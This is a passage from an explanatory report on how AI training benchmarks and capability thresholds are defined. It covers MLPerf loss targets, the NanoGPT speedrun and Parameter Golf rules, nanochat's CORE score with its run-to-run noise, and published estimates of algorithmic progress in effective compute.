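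The gap between the mean and the minimum lets contestants converge somewhat faster than the reference average. There is no upper limit, because learning slowly only lengthens the contestant's own time. According to Dell, a valid submission must not converge faster than the reference allows. *MLPerf Training*, MLCommons' official results page, instead says that when a model needed fewer passes than the reference with the same settings, MLCommons adjusted its time to the expected number of passes. If the expected number is the reference mean, a ten-minute result for the rejected runs would become 10 × 215,040/180,576, or about 11.9 minutes.

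### Three targets for language models

MLPerf has set targets for training three language models on C4, a large collection of cleaned English web text. MLCommons states these targets as "log perplexity", which equals loss in nats per token.

| Model | Target loss | Perplexity | Starting weights | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 2.69 | 14.7 | partly trained by MLCommons | until v4.1 (2024) |
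| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.6 | 270 | Meta's finished model | since v5.0 (2025) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 | 27.1 | random | since v5.1 (2025) |

The largest and most recent model has by far the worst number because of how MLCommons made the 405B benchmark repeatable, so these numbers can't be used to compare the models' abilities.

Training such a model from scratch would cost far too much for a contest, so the benchmark has to cover a short stretch of training. For GPT-3, MLCommons trained the model from random weights to a stable intermediate state, called a checkpoint, and contestants continued from there. The MLCommons task force tried the same with Llama 3.1 405B, training a checkpoint on 32 billion tokens. When the task force resumed training from this checkpoint, the loss curves varied more than it could accept. It concluded that the model was still in a very early and unstable phase, as ResNet-50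 had been in its first 30 passes.

The task force then tried Meta's finished, released model. Its training was stable, but the model was already too good to improve on C4, so the task force couldn't time its progress to a target. They therefore replaced Meta's tokenizer with the 32,000-token tokenizer of another model, Mixtral 8x22B. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and the benchmark loads only the first 32,000 of Meta's 128,256 lists. Most of these now belong to different pieces of text from the ones Meta trained them on, so the model has to relearn its vocabulary.

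A model that gave all 32,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of ln 32,000, or 10.4 nats. The target of 5.6 is a point the model passes as it recovers from a high loss that the task force created deliberately. This target suits the contest because contestants can reach it quickly and at consistent times, but it is almost useless as a measure of what Llama 3.1 405B can do, since the same network with its own tokenizer would predict the text far better.

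For the 8B model, MLCommons kept Meta's tokenizer and started from random weights, so contestants don't have to handle a checkpoint. AMD, a chip maker and MLPerf participant, describes this benchmark as an early part of training, where progress is fast at first and then slows. That seems to conflict with the 405B team's experience that early training varies too much. But a small model takes little enough compute to run many times, which allows more variation per run. The target may also lie in the slowdown, when the runs have had time to become more similar.

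For the 8B target, MLCommons specifies the first 91,205 passages of C4's validation set, in their original order, as the validation text. Each evaluation scores the first 1,024 sequences made from this text, about 8.4 million tokens. The 405B benchmark uses the same passages but scores 5,760 sequences, about 47 million tokens. A sequence holds about 16 passages on average. The program shuffles the training text, which comes from the last quarter of C4's training files, but always keeps the validation text in the same order. Two laboratories that follow these instructions will use the same sample, tokenizer and context length.

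### When the name of the quantity is wrong

A target must also be labeled with the correct metric. MLCommons describes the 8B benchmark's criterion as a "validation loss perplexity" of 3.3. A true perplexity of 3.3 would be a loss of 1.19 nats, which is far too low for a model trained on under two billion tokens of web text, so the 3.3 must be the logarithm of the perplexity.

A more serious confusion concerns the benchmark that times how long a system takes to adapt Llama 2 70B to a collection of government reports and their summaries, with a target of 0.925. AMD's guide to reproducing its 2026 results calls this target a ROUGE-2 score, which measures how many pairs of neighbouring words a generated summary shares with one written by a person. MLCommons' results page, which defers to the rules as the final authority, lists it as cross-entropy loss. The value supports MLCommons' listing.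 ROUGE-2 runs from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.925 would mean that the model reproduced the human summaries almost word for word. A loss of 0.925 is a perplexity of about 2.5, which is plausible for a model adapted to such text.

Anyone who took AMD's description literally would reverse the test, because a loss must fall to the target and a ROUGE-2 score must rise to it. AMD's own runs are probably unaffected, since the software computes the loss regardless of the name used in the guide. The same mistake in a law or company policy could change the test if readers have to write the software themselves.

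### How much variation remains

Even after the averaging, MLCommons expects training times to vary by "very roughly" 2.5% in either direction for image benchmarks and 5% for others. Converting this variation into loss requires the slope of the learning curve. For example, if doubling the training of the 8B model near its target lowered the loss by 0.2 nats, the 5.6% spread between reference runs would correspond to about 0.016 nats.

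The percentages seem to date from the first rounds. Mattson and colleagues chose the number of runs so that 90% of entries from the same system would be within 5% for image tasks and 10% for the rest. If those are the full widths of the ranges, they match the later figures of ±2.5% and ±5%. The 2024 edition of MLCommons' results page, *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results*, already had the same wording.

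It is doubtful whether the stated margins hold for the 2026 rounds. MLCommons' page still carried them in early June 2026, but its list of benchmarks ended with v5.0, from the year before. The v6.0 results, published later that month, included new benchmarks such as GPT-OSS 20B, which MLCommons also starts from random weights. Nothing on the page shows that anyone had measured how much results on the new benchmarks vary. The reference runs for Llama 3.1 8B allow a partial check of the margins. Their standard deviation is 5.6%, so about 90% of ten-run results would fall within 3% of the true average, inside the stated ±5%. With only three runs, the range would widen to about 6%. A three-run benchmark such as Llama 3.1 405B therefore meets the ±5% margin only if its single runs have a standard deviation below about 4.5%.

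NVIDIA (2026) reported a time of 7.07 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 processors in the v6.0 round. The 5% margin either way gives a range of 6.7 to 7.4 minutes, so a lower-ranked rival system with a time of 7.3 minutes might be equally fast.

### Why the procedure can't compare architectures

MLPerf makes different companies' results comparable by giving them the same model, data and tokenizer. Its targets have a clear meaning only under those conditions, so MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* forbid comparing MLPerf results with any others. Two MLPerf results can be compared only if they come from the same benchmark in compatible versions.

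MLPerf also has an *open division*, where contestants may use another architecture or training method as long as they keep the dataset and the quality measure. An entry can show that a new design reaches the target, but comparing designs with different tokenizers fairly would require a target in bits per byte.

The check on learning speed shows most clearly that the closed division leaves out architectural improvements. A better architecture would reach the same loss with less training, which the reference convergence points are meant to catch. Someone testing whether a finished model of unknown design has crossed a capability threshold can use MLPerf's fixed validation file and exact evaluation settings, but has no reference runs to compare the model with.

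## "GPT-2 level" defined twice: by validation loss and by benchmark score

GPT-2 is a family of four language models that OpenAI released in 2019, with 124 million to about 1.6 billion parameters. In two public contests, programmers compete to train a "GPT-2 level" model as fast as possible on a computer with eight NVIDIA H100 processors. Both contests, unlike MLPerf's closed division, allow contestants to redesign the model, so the entries have little in common besides the target.

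In the NanoGPT speedrun, the target is a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. In nanochat, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's program for training a small chatbot from scratch, the target is a score above 0.256525 on CORE, an average over 22 benchmarks. The loss target is based on the smallest GPT-2 model and the CORE target on the largest, which is the main reason the speedrun record is about 80 seconds and the nanochat record is nearly two hours.

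The 3.28 loss comes from a replica of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, not from OpenAI's own model. Karpathy trained the replica on FineWeb in 2024, which took 45 minutes. Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues (2024) adopted this loss as the target in *Modded-NanoGPT*, the speedrun's code repository, and describe the replica as on par with the original. They also run a second track with a target of 2.92, taken from a 350-million-parameter replica.

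### The speedrun's rules

A new record has to satisfy three rules. Contestants may not change the streams of training and validation tokens. They may not use extra compiler options, which can save a few seconds of training but add half an hour of preparation. They must also submit enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that the mean loss is at most 3.28. Jordan and colleagues call everything else "fair game", including the architecture, the optimizer, the batch size and the sequence length.

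Jordan and colleagues define the target more exactly than most published thresholds. A model must give the first 10,485,760 tokens of the validation text a probability of at least

exp(−3.28 × 10,485,760)

This settles which tokens count and how to average over them. It also requires a model whose probabilities for all possible continuations add up to one. Readers can still disagree about the definition. Gundlach says in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that entries must use no more than about 124 million active parameters per token, but the repository's rules as of late 2025 do not include this limit.

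Fixing the tokens keeps the loss per token comparable, but it rules out some real improvements. In January 2025, a contestant reached the target in 2.77 minutes, when the official record was 2.99, by replacing the tokenizer. The new tokenizer had a vocabulary nearly half the size but covered as many bytes per token, which made the model smaller and faster. Jordan and colleagues list the run as notable but outside the rules.

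Progress within the rules has been fast. METR (2026), a research group that measures the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the record time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds). Three Yale students lowered it to 81.2 seconds in May 2026, according to *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), written by one of them. A June post listed on Backlist claims 77.34 seconds.

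Even when code is published, people may misunderstand what it does. One of the records METR examined came from an AI agent named Station, which discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for the attention window. Human contestants had overlooked this for months, and anyone who described the procedure from the source code would have been wrong.

### What ten runs can show

The significance test compares the mean loss m of n runs with the target, in units of its standard error:

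t = (3.28 − m) / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation between runs. For ten runs, t must be at least 2.82 to give p < 0.01. djdumpling found a standard deviation of about 0.0014 nats, so the mean of ten runs must be about 3.2787 or lower. In effect, the rule sets a guard band of 0.0013 nats and puts the burden of proof on the contestant.

The students' own record shows how the test works in practice. They ran three versions of the program ten times each, on a machine with H200 processors:

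| Version | Training steps | Time in seconds | Mean loss | Standard deviation | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous program | 1,440 | 80.40 | 3.27941 | 0.00145 | 1.3 |
| Previous program, cut short | 1,410 | 78.76 | 3.28316 | 0.00093 | −10.7 |
| New program | 1,410 | 79.85 | 3.27865 | 0.00105 | 4.1 |

Training for 30 fewer steps, or 2%, raised the loss by 0.0038 nats and put the mean clearly above the target. The students then added 36 trainable numbers that let the attention layers remove redundant information from their output. This added about a second and lowered the loss by more than 0.0038 nats. Ten runs per version are enough to detect these effects, even though each is only two or three times the standard deviation of a single run.

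djdumpling gives p ≈ 0.0014 for the improvement over the previous program, but that figure fits the comparison with 3.28. The two programs' means differ by only 0.00076 nats, and with this much variation a difference of that size, or a larger one, would arise by chance about one time in ten. The record doesn't depend on that difference, because the rule asks only whether the mean loss is at most 3.28.

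The previous program would have failed the test on these ten runs, with p of about 0.12. Its mean loss is only 0.0006 nats below the target, and confirming so small a margin would take about 35 runs. Contestants could easily do that many, since together they take less than an hour of training.

The test doesn't account for how many ideas were tried, and adding to the winning program's original runs doesn't fix that. The students tried a couple of dozen ideas before one worked. If 24 variants all had a true mean of exactly 3.28, the chance that at least one would pass at p < 0.01 is about 21%. METR notes that the public record contains only the ideas that succeeded, so nobody can correct for the number of attempts. The best protection is a fresh set of runs. When the students repeated the measurement on a rented H100 machine, 11 runs averaged 3.27890, which also passes.

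The loss varied much less between the two machines than the time did. The mean loss differed by 0.00025 nats, well within chance. The previous program took 85.9 seconds on the rented H100 machine, about 5% more than its official time of roughly 81.8 seconds on the same type of processor. The new record beat that official time by only 0.6 seconds, so a ranking by time is reliable only if all entries run on the same equipment.

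### Four records that missed the target

Jordan and colleagues waive the significance test for entries that speed up the program without changing the learning method, since such changes shouldn't affect the loss. Records 22 to 25, set between May and July 2025, qualified for the waiver. The holder of record 24 then ran the statistics anyway and found that records 23 and 24, and very likely 22 and 25, had a mean loss of about 3.281.

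The cause was probably a change made by Keller Jordan, the contest's founder, rather than any of the four. When he re-timed record 21 with a new version of PyTorch, the software the program runs on, he also altered the constants that convert the model's output layer to 8-bit numbers. He expected this to improve the loss slightly, and every later entry inherited the change. He let the records stand because undoing the change would probably make them valid, and record 26 brought the loss back below the target.

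If the runs varied as much in 2025 as they did a year later, a program with a true mean of 3.281 would have finished below 3.28 in about one run out of four, so a contestant who looked at a single log could easily have missed the problem. The waiver depends on separating engineering from learning, but rounding and number formats affect both.

### The effect of free sequence length

The original replica could use at most 1,024 tokens at a time, but Jordan and colleagues allow speedrun evaluation at any sequence length that yields a valid probability model. Record 12 moved to sequences of about 64,000 tokens and cut the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. It also adopted faster software for computing attention, so the longer context accounts for an unknown share of the speedup.

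Later contestants went further and gave the model a longer attention window during the test than during training. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR Dropped by 20% in 3 Months*, a record-holder's account, describes a model trained with windows of up to 1,408 tokens, extended to 2,560 after training. The longer windows seem to help the model find earlier passages that resemble the current one. In the author's example, the model predicts an odd web address perfectly the second time it occurs, and a longer window is more likely to include the first occurrence.

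No published comparison isolates the effect of context length on the 3.28 validation loss, but experiments by Hutchins and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Going from 512 to 2,048 tokens lowered perplexity on old books by about 3%, or 0.03 nats. That would be about 20 times the standard deviation between speedrun runs. If 30 training steps lower the loss by 0.0038 nats, a 0.03-nat drop would take about 240 steps, a sixth of the whole training. The gain on FineWeb is probably smaller, because the speedrun models can't attend to tokens before the start of a document and many web pages are shorter than the window.

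The freedom is fair to the contestants because they all have it, but it makes reaching 3.28 weaker evidence that an entry matches the replica. A current entry that reaches 3.28 with a long window might not reach it with the replica's 1,024 tokens, so the two models may be equal only under the current rules.

A rule about finished models could prescribe the context length, so that two laboratories would get the same value. Or it could use the lowest loss that any setting produces. That seems closer to the purpose of a safety threshold, because the people who use a model can also choose its settings. But the evaluator would then have to search for the best setting, and a laboratory that searched harder would report a lower loss.

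### Parameter Golf: bits per byte and a minimum improvement

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, which ran from March 18 to April 30, 2026, reversed the speedrun's format by fixing the resources and ranking entries by loss. According to its documentation on Mintlify, training is limited to ten minutes on eight H100s, and the finished entry to 16 megabytes. Entries are scored in bits per byte on FineWeb's validation text.

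The contest leaves the sequence length free as well, and Mintlify's *record submissions* page encourages contestants to push their evaluation methods as hard as their training methods, but the evaluation must also finish within ten minutes on the same hardware. Such a cap is a useful compromise between a prescribed context length and an unlimited search, because it limits the effort an evaluator can put into lowering the loss.

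To count as a record in Parameter Golf, an entry must beat the previous best by at least 0.005 nats at p < 0.01. Without this minimum, contestants could take the lead from one another by chance, because the loss to beat changes with every record. The speedrun doesn't need a minimum improvement in loss because it tests each entry against a fixed threshold.

The required improvement of 0.005 nats is a little over twice the standard deviation between seeds in *Record*, a submission by the contestant Gusanidas (2026). The model averaged 1.1108 bits per byte over five seeds, evaluated on sequences of 6,144 tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.0013. Gusanidas also gives the loss as 1.8755 nats per token, which implies about 2.4 bytes per token and a standard deviation of 0.0022 nats. If contestants have to prove the full 0.005-nat improvement with five runs that vary this much, their mean must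 improve by nearly 0.009 nats.

The leaderboard scores in bits per byte but states the margin in nats per token, so the margin depends on the tokenizer, which bits per byte was meant to prevent. A margin of 0.005 nats per token is 0.0030 bits per byte with about 2.4 bytes per token, but 0.0016 with 4.5 bytes per token. A contestant with longer tokens would therefore have to clear a smaller margin in bits per byte. Stating the margin in bits per byte would avoid this.

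### How CORE is computed

Karpathy took CORE from *DataComp-LM* (2024), a paper on choosing training data for language models. CORE's 22 tasks include ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. Some tasks have two or four answer choices, and in others the model must produce the answer itself.

Raw accuracies on such different tasks can't be averaged sensibly, because guessing alone gets half of the two-option questions right and almost none of the open ones. CORE therefore rescales each accuracy a by the accuracy g that guessing would achieve:

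centred score = (a − g) / (1 − g)

A centred score is 0 for a model that only guesses and 1 for a perfect model. An accuracy of 40% on four-option questions becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20, and an accuracy of 60% on two-option questions also becomes 0.20. CORE is the plain average of the 22 centred scores. The largest version of GPT-2 scored 0.256525, about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

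The formula gives different weights to different questions. One percentage point of accuracy adds 0.02 to the centred score of a two-option task but only 0.01 to that of an open-ended task. Each task also has the same weight, however few questions it contains. The threshold is stated to six decimal places, but one more right answer on a two-option task with 100 questions raises CORE by 0.01 × 2/22, or about 0.0009, which is enough to change the fourth decimal place.

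To enter the contest, a programmer trains a model, runs all of CORE once at the end, and reports the training time if the score is above 0.256525. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, contestants should also report the validation loss in bits per byte, because CORE "can be a little bit noisy". These are the first five records, all from 2026:

| Record | Date | Hours | Runs reported | CORE | Bits per byte |
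|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 29 | 3.04 | 1 | 0.25851 | 0.74833 |
| 2 | February 2 | 2.91 | 1 | 0.2578 | 0.74504 |
| 3 | February 5 | 2.76 | 1 | 0.26024 | 0.74645 |
| 4 | March 3 | 2.02 | 7 | 0.25714 (mean) | 0.71854 |
| 5 | March 9 | 1.80 | 5 | 0.2690 (mean) | 0.71808 |

A sixth record, of 1.65 hours with a CORE score of 0.2626, appears in Apidog's *Train Your Own ChatGPT*, a software vendor's blog post.

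### Seven identical runs

For the fourth record, Karpathy ran the same command seven times and got scores of 0.25373, 0.2584, 0.25489, 0.2568, 0.25732, 0.26765 and 0.25119. Their mean, 0.25714, is above GPT-2's score, so he accepted the recipe.

Three of the seven runs score below the threshold. The mean is above it by 0.0006, less than a third of the standard error of 0.0020 (the standard deviation is 0.0052). The speedrun's test gives t = 0.31 and p of about 0.38, well above the required 0.01. Without the best run, the mean falls to 0.2554, below GPT-2's score.

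How many runs would settle the matter? If the true mean and standard deviation are the ones Karpathy observed, the expected result reaches p = 0.01 at

n = (2.33 × 0.0052 / 0.0006)²

or roughly 400 runs with unrounded values, and even then the test would succeed only about half the time. For a success rate of 80%, he would need more than 700. Four hundred runs at 2.02 hours each would occupy the machine for 34 days. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), put the cost of the first record's 3.04 hours at about $73, and at that rate the 400 runs would come to around $19,000. For comparison, he estimates that training the original GPT-2 cost $43,000.

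The number is so high because the recipe scores so close to the threshold. Karpathy could have used less compute by training each model a little longer to raise the mean. With ten runs and the same spread, a mean of about 0.2612 would have passed. But a contestant who wants the shortest possible time has good reason to stay near the threshold, so close cases will be common wherever a record or a safeguard depends on one.

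The spread also casts doubt on the first three records, because each is based on one reported score. Their margins over GPT-2 range from 0.0013 to 0.0037, all less than one standard deviation if those recipes varied as much as the fourth. A recipe whose average score equals GPT-2's would do at least as well as the second record in about 40% of runs. A recipe whose average is one standard deviation below GPT-2's score would have a 70% chance of passing at least once in seven runs.

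These seven runs measure repeatability under nearly ideal conditions. Each used the same command, code and order of training data, and the scores differed only because the training program is, in Karpathy's words, "mildly non-deterministic". Although the documents had already been thoroughly shuffled, he found that changing their order could give slightly better results, and that the default order was among the unlucky ones. Two laboratories that each shuffle the data themselves should expect a wider spread than 0.0052.

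Earlier controlled experiments showed similar noise. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their seeds and compared their scores on 13 benchmarks. They could often reduce the variation at this size by having the model complete a text instead of choosing among lettered options. More elaborate methods borrowed from human testing helped little.

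Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured how much a benchmark score fluctuates between checkpoints late in training. They compared this noise with the benchmark's signal, its ability to separate better models from worse ones, and found that benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio are more reliable for making decisions based on small models. They suggest replacing accuracy with a loss-based measure, dropping the noisiest tasks from an average, and averaging over several checkpoints.

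Only some of these remedies suit a threshold based on an old model's score. Dropping tasks from CORE would also change GPT-2's score, so GPT-2 would have to be measured again to set a new threshold. Averaging over checkpoints would compare an averaged score for the new model with a single measurement of GPT-2, because OpenAI released only GPT-2's final checkpoint. The loss-based measure is the most promising, since a small change in the model's probabilities can flip a right-or-wrong answer but changes the loss only slightly.

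When a threshold applies to finished models, this variation between runs reflects real differences between the models, not measurement error. Four of Karpathy's seven models score above the line and three below, and anyone who repeats the test with the same software should get nearly the same verdicts. But all seven come from the same recipe at the same cost, and no buyer or regulator would consider them different products. A developer who wanted to avoid a safeguard could train several copies and release one that scored below the line, such as the one at 0.25119.

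### A higher score at the same loss

For the fifth record, Karpathy adopted improvements that an automated search had found by experimenting on a smaller model, and cut the training data by 8%. Five identical runs had an average score of 0.2690, which is 0.0125 above GPT-2. The recipe passes the speedrun's test unless the standard deviation between runs was above 0.0074, which is well over the standard deviation for the fourth record.

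With so much room, Karpathy could have shortened the training further. He stopped because the validation loss, at 0.71808 bits per byte, was only slightly below the fourth record's 0.71854. In effect, he applied a second threshold that isn't in the contest's rules. nanochat calls the loss a "great, smooth metric" with less noise than CORE, and he didn't want to accept a model with a worse loss.

Between these recipes, the loss fell by less than 0.1%, while CORE rose by 0.012, about four times the standard error of the difference if both sets of runs vary alike. Chance variation between repeated runs is therefore unlikely to explain the rise in CORE. The improvements may have helped with the 22 tasks more than with predicting text in general. The fourth recipe may also have suffered from its unlucky data order while the fifth didn't. In that case, all five runs would share the same advantage,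 and repeating them would not reveal it.

The reported loss dropped by 0.028 bits per byte between the third record and the fourth, far more than in any other step, but this drop doesn't measure how much the model improved. Karpathy had switched the training data from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, to ClimbMix, a dataset from NVIDIA. The validation text changed too, because nanochat takes it from the same source as the training text. According to nanochat, the losses before and after the switch are not comparable. Bits per byte corrects for differences between tokenizers, but not for differences in how hard the texts are to predict.

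CORE scores remained comparable after the switch because the questions stayed the same. Loss on a fixed outside text would also have remained comparable, but it would favor models trained on similar text, as WikiText perplexity does. The speedrun avoids both problems by fixing the training and validation data, so, as Gundlach points out, it can show almost nothing about progress from better data.

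Benchmarks are also subject to that bias. Gundlach notes that Karpathy's earlier replicas matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag with much less training text, but that FineWeb-Edu may be closer to what HellaSwag tests without being better in general. The same could be true of ClimbMix and the 22 tasks in CORE. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success. According to nanochat, another contributor, ddudek, discovered that ClimbMix worked better, and Karpathy adopted it after it shortened the time needed to reach GPT-2's score.

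## How much compute a threshold takes: algorithmic progress and effective compute

The NanoGPT speedrun measures progress by holding performance fixed and recording how quickly contestants can reach it. Researchers who study how fast AI methods improve use the same design over longer periods. They usually count arithmetic operations instead of minutes, so that faster chips don't pass for better methods. They pick a level of performance, find how much training compute an old and a new method each need to reach it, and divide one by the other:

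gain = (compute the old method needs) / (compute the new method needs)

This ratio is the *compute-equivalent gain*. A method that reaches the level with a third of the operations has a gain of 3. *Effective compute* is the number of operations the old method would have needed for the same result, so a model trained by the new method with 10²¹ operations has an effective compute of 3 × 10²¹. Any error in measuring the level of performance carries over into both figures.

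### AlexNet's accuracy as the yardstick

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as their threshold. Their own copy of AlexNet reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. To calculate the compute newer classifiers needed to match AlexNet, they multiplied the number of passes through the training images by the operations per pass. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, with 22 times fewer passes and half the operations per pass. The compute required had halved about every 16 months.

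The figure of 44 is sensitive to small changes in the accuracy target. AlexNet trained for 90 passes but had already reached 78.8% after 62. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a gain of 30, so 0.3 percentage points of accuracy account for almost a third of the result. AlexNet's learning curve was nearly flat by then, so a small difference in the target made a large difference in the training needed, as it does in MLPerf.

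The training schedule mattered even more. The standard recipe cut the learning rate tenfold after 30 passes, and many of the newer models reached AlexNet's accuracy on the next pass. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cut with a gradual decline for every model except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold but hardly changed the models' final accuracy. A recipe tuned for the best final accuracy can be slow to reach a lower threshold, so a measured gain depends partly on whether anyone has tuned the new method for that threshold.

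The measured gain also depends on the unit. The number of operations needed to reach ResNet-50's higher accuracy fell tenfold, but contestants in a public competition cut the dollar cost by a factor of 184, from $2,323 to $12.60. Their savings came partly from cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips.

Hernandez and Brown also estimated that effective compute in the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. The number of operations grew by a factor of 300,000, which implies a factor of 25 for better methods. Multiplying the 300,000 by the 25 assumes that a gain measured on AlexNet-sized training runs also holds for the largest ones.

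### Stricter thresholds, faster progress

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed how strongly the rate depends on the accuracy chosen. They estimated the halving time at five thresholds on ImageNet, this time counting only the model's single best guess. The last column converts their figures into yearly factors:

| Accuracy required | Halving time in months | Yearly fall in compute needed |
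|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000× |

The 250,000-fold efficiency gain in the last row is implausibly large for one year of progress in image classifiers. It comes out so high because the compute that an old method needs grows without limit as the threshold approaches the best accuracy the method can reach. In the formula that Erdil and Besiroglu fitted to published results, accuracy is the product of a compute term and a data term, each between 0 and 1, so the data term sets a ceiling. Their central estimates put that ceiling at about 86% for a 2012 method with AlexNet's training images, so no amount of compute would have taken such a method to 88%.

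At an easy threshold, by contrast, an old method can make up for its weakness with moderately more compute, so better methods appear to have contributed little. Erdil and Besiroglu give this as one reason why their overall estimate of the halving time, nine months, is shorter than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found. It can't be the main reason, because AlexNet gets about 63% on this measure, and Erdil and Besiroglu's own table gives a halving time of 7.7 months at 60%. The two teams also used different models and different ways of estimating compute, and these differences seem to matter here at least as much as the threshold.

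### One formula for every level

Ho and colleagues, whose WikiText data supplied the earlier figures on evaluation noise, avoided choosing a single threshold by fitting one formula to all their language models. They started from a *scaling law*, an equation that predicts loss from a model's size and training data, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 with their Chinchilla model:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

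N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even for a perfect model because text is partly unpredictable. A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, which grow by a fixed percentage each year:

N_eff = N × exp(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × exp(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so effective compute grows at the combined rate a + b, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(a + b) years. The fit gives the halving time of 8.4 months reported earlier, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 per year.

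The data determine the sum a + b much better than either a or b. Fits that assign more of the progress to parameters assign less to data, and neither rate is statistically significant alone. The halving time also depends on how one counts training data. When Ho and colleagues counted repeated passes over the same text and left out the roughly 90 models with an unknown number of passes, the halving time fell to 3.5 months. When they kept those models and assumed a single pass, it was 9.1 months.

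Ho and colleagues also tried the simpler method of Hernandez and Brown, comparing models that match an older one. The halving time was 14.9 months at the level of Megatron-LM, 5.9 at the level of GPT-2 and 6.9 at the level of Gopher, a larger model from 2021. But the loss ranges for Megatron-LM (2.87 to 3.06 nats) and GPT-2 (2.79 to 2.93) overlap, so the difference in level can hardly explain rates that differ by a factor of 2.5. Few models had a suitable loss and a known amount of compute, and the choice of models probably explains much of the gap.

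A weakness of the formula is that each year's improvement multiplies effective compute by the same factor for small and large models. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, but no comparison in the data shows a gain that large.

### The gain from an LSTM to a transformer

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing gain by running experiments that compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Their models had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and all used the same tokenizer, web text and validation procedure. For each design, they plotted the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute, subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats, and fitted a curve.

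At 3.4 nats above the floor, a total loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At 2.5 nats above the floor it needed 29 times as much. The fitted curves show why. Writing x for the loss above the floor, each curve has the form

x = A × C^(−α), so C = (A/x)^(1/α)

The exponent α is 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. Dividing the LSTM's C by the transformer's gives a gain proportional to x raised to the power −(1/0.067 − 1/0.093), or about −4.2. Each 10% cut in the loss above the floor therefore raises the gain by about 55%. A gain of "eight times" is meaningful only if the loss at which it was measured is also given, so Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute instead of a single number.

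Their curves give a 77-fold gain at the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared. They compare this with a 60-fold gain that they credit to Ho and colleagues, but that figure seems to be the 61-fold gain that Ho and colleagues quote from Hernandez and Brown for a translation test. Ho and colleagues' own estimate for the transformer is 7.2-fold, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. It comes from a formula in which switching to a transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale, so the formula can't reproduce a gain that grows with compute.

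Most of the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave small gains, and the gains didn't multiply. The product of the individually measured gains from the LSTM to a modern transformer is 21.7, but a model with all the changes had a gain of only 7.9. A developer who estimates effective compute by multiplying published gains would overstate it.

To compare their results with the 22,000, Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the compute of a leading model in 2023, tens of thousands of times more than their largest runs used. They estimated a total gain of 3,360 over an LSTM. Most of it came from the transformer and from Hoffmann and colleagues' better balance between model size and training data, both of which matter more at larger scale. The estimate depends heavily on the gap between the two exponents. If that gap were 25% smaller or larger, and the curves kept their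 measured position at 10¹⁶ operations, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. At 10¹⁶ operations, the gain might be only about 20.

Measured algorithmic progress depends as much on the reference method as on the scale. Suppose a company trains ever larger transformers with a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Its methods improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but have a constant twofold gain over ordinary transformers. The apparent progress arises because LSTMs become less efficient relative to transformers as compute grows.

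### Later estimates and why they differ

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected to the 8.4-month estimate on statistical grounds. Developers decide how much compute to spend partly based on qualities of a method that don't appear in the data, so a fit to published models mixes up the effect of the method with the effect of the compute. Gundlach and colleagues interpret this to mean that the true gain could be about a tenth of 22,000, which is close to their own total.

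A newer estimate points the other way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a capability score that they derived from 1,324 results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, and predicts a score of 50% where the two are equal. It puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test. They then related capability to training compute F:

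capability = k × ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the method. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but not in method. Only the LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. Their average k is 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

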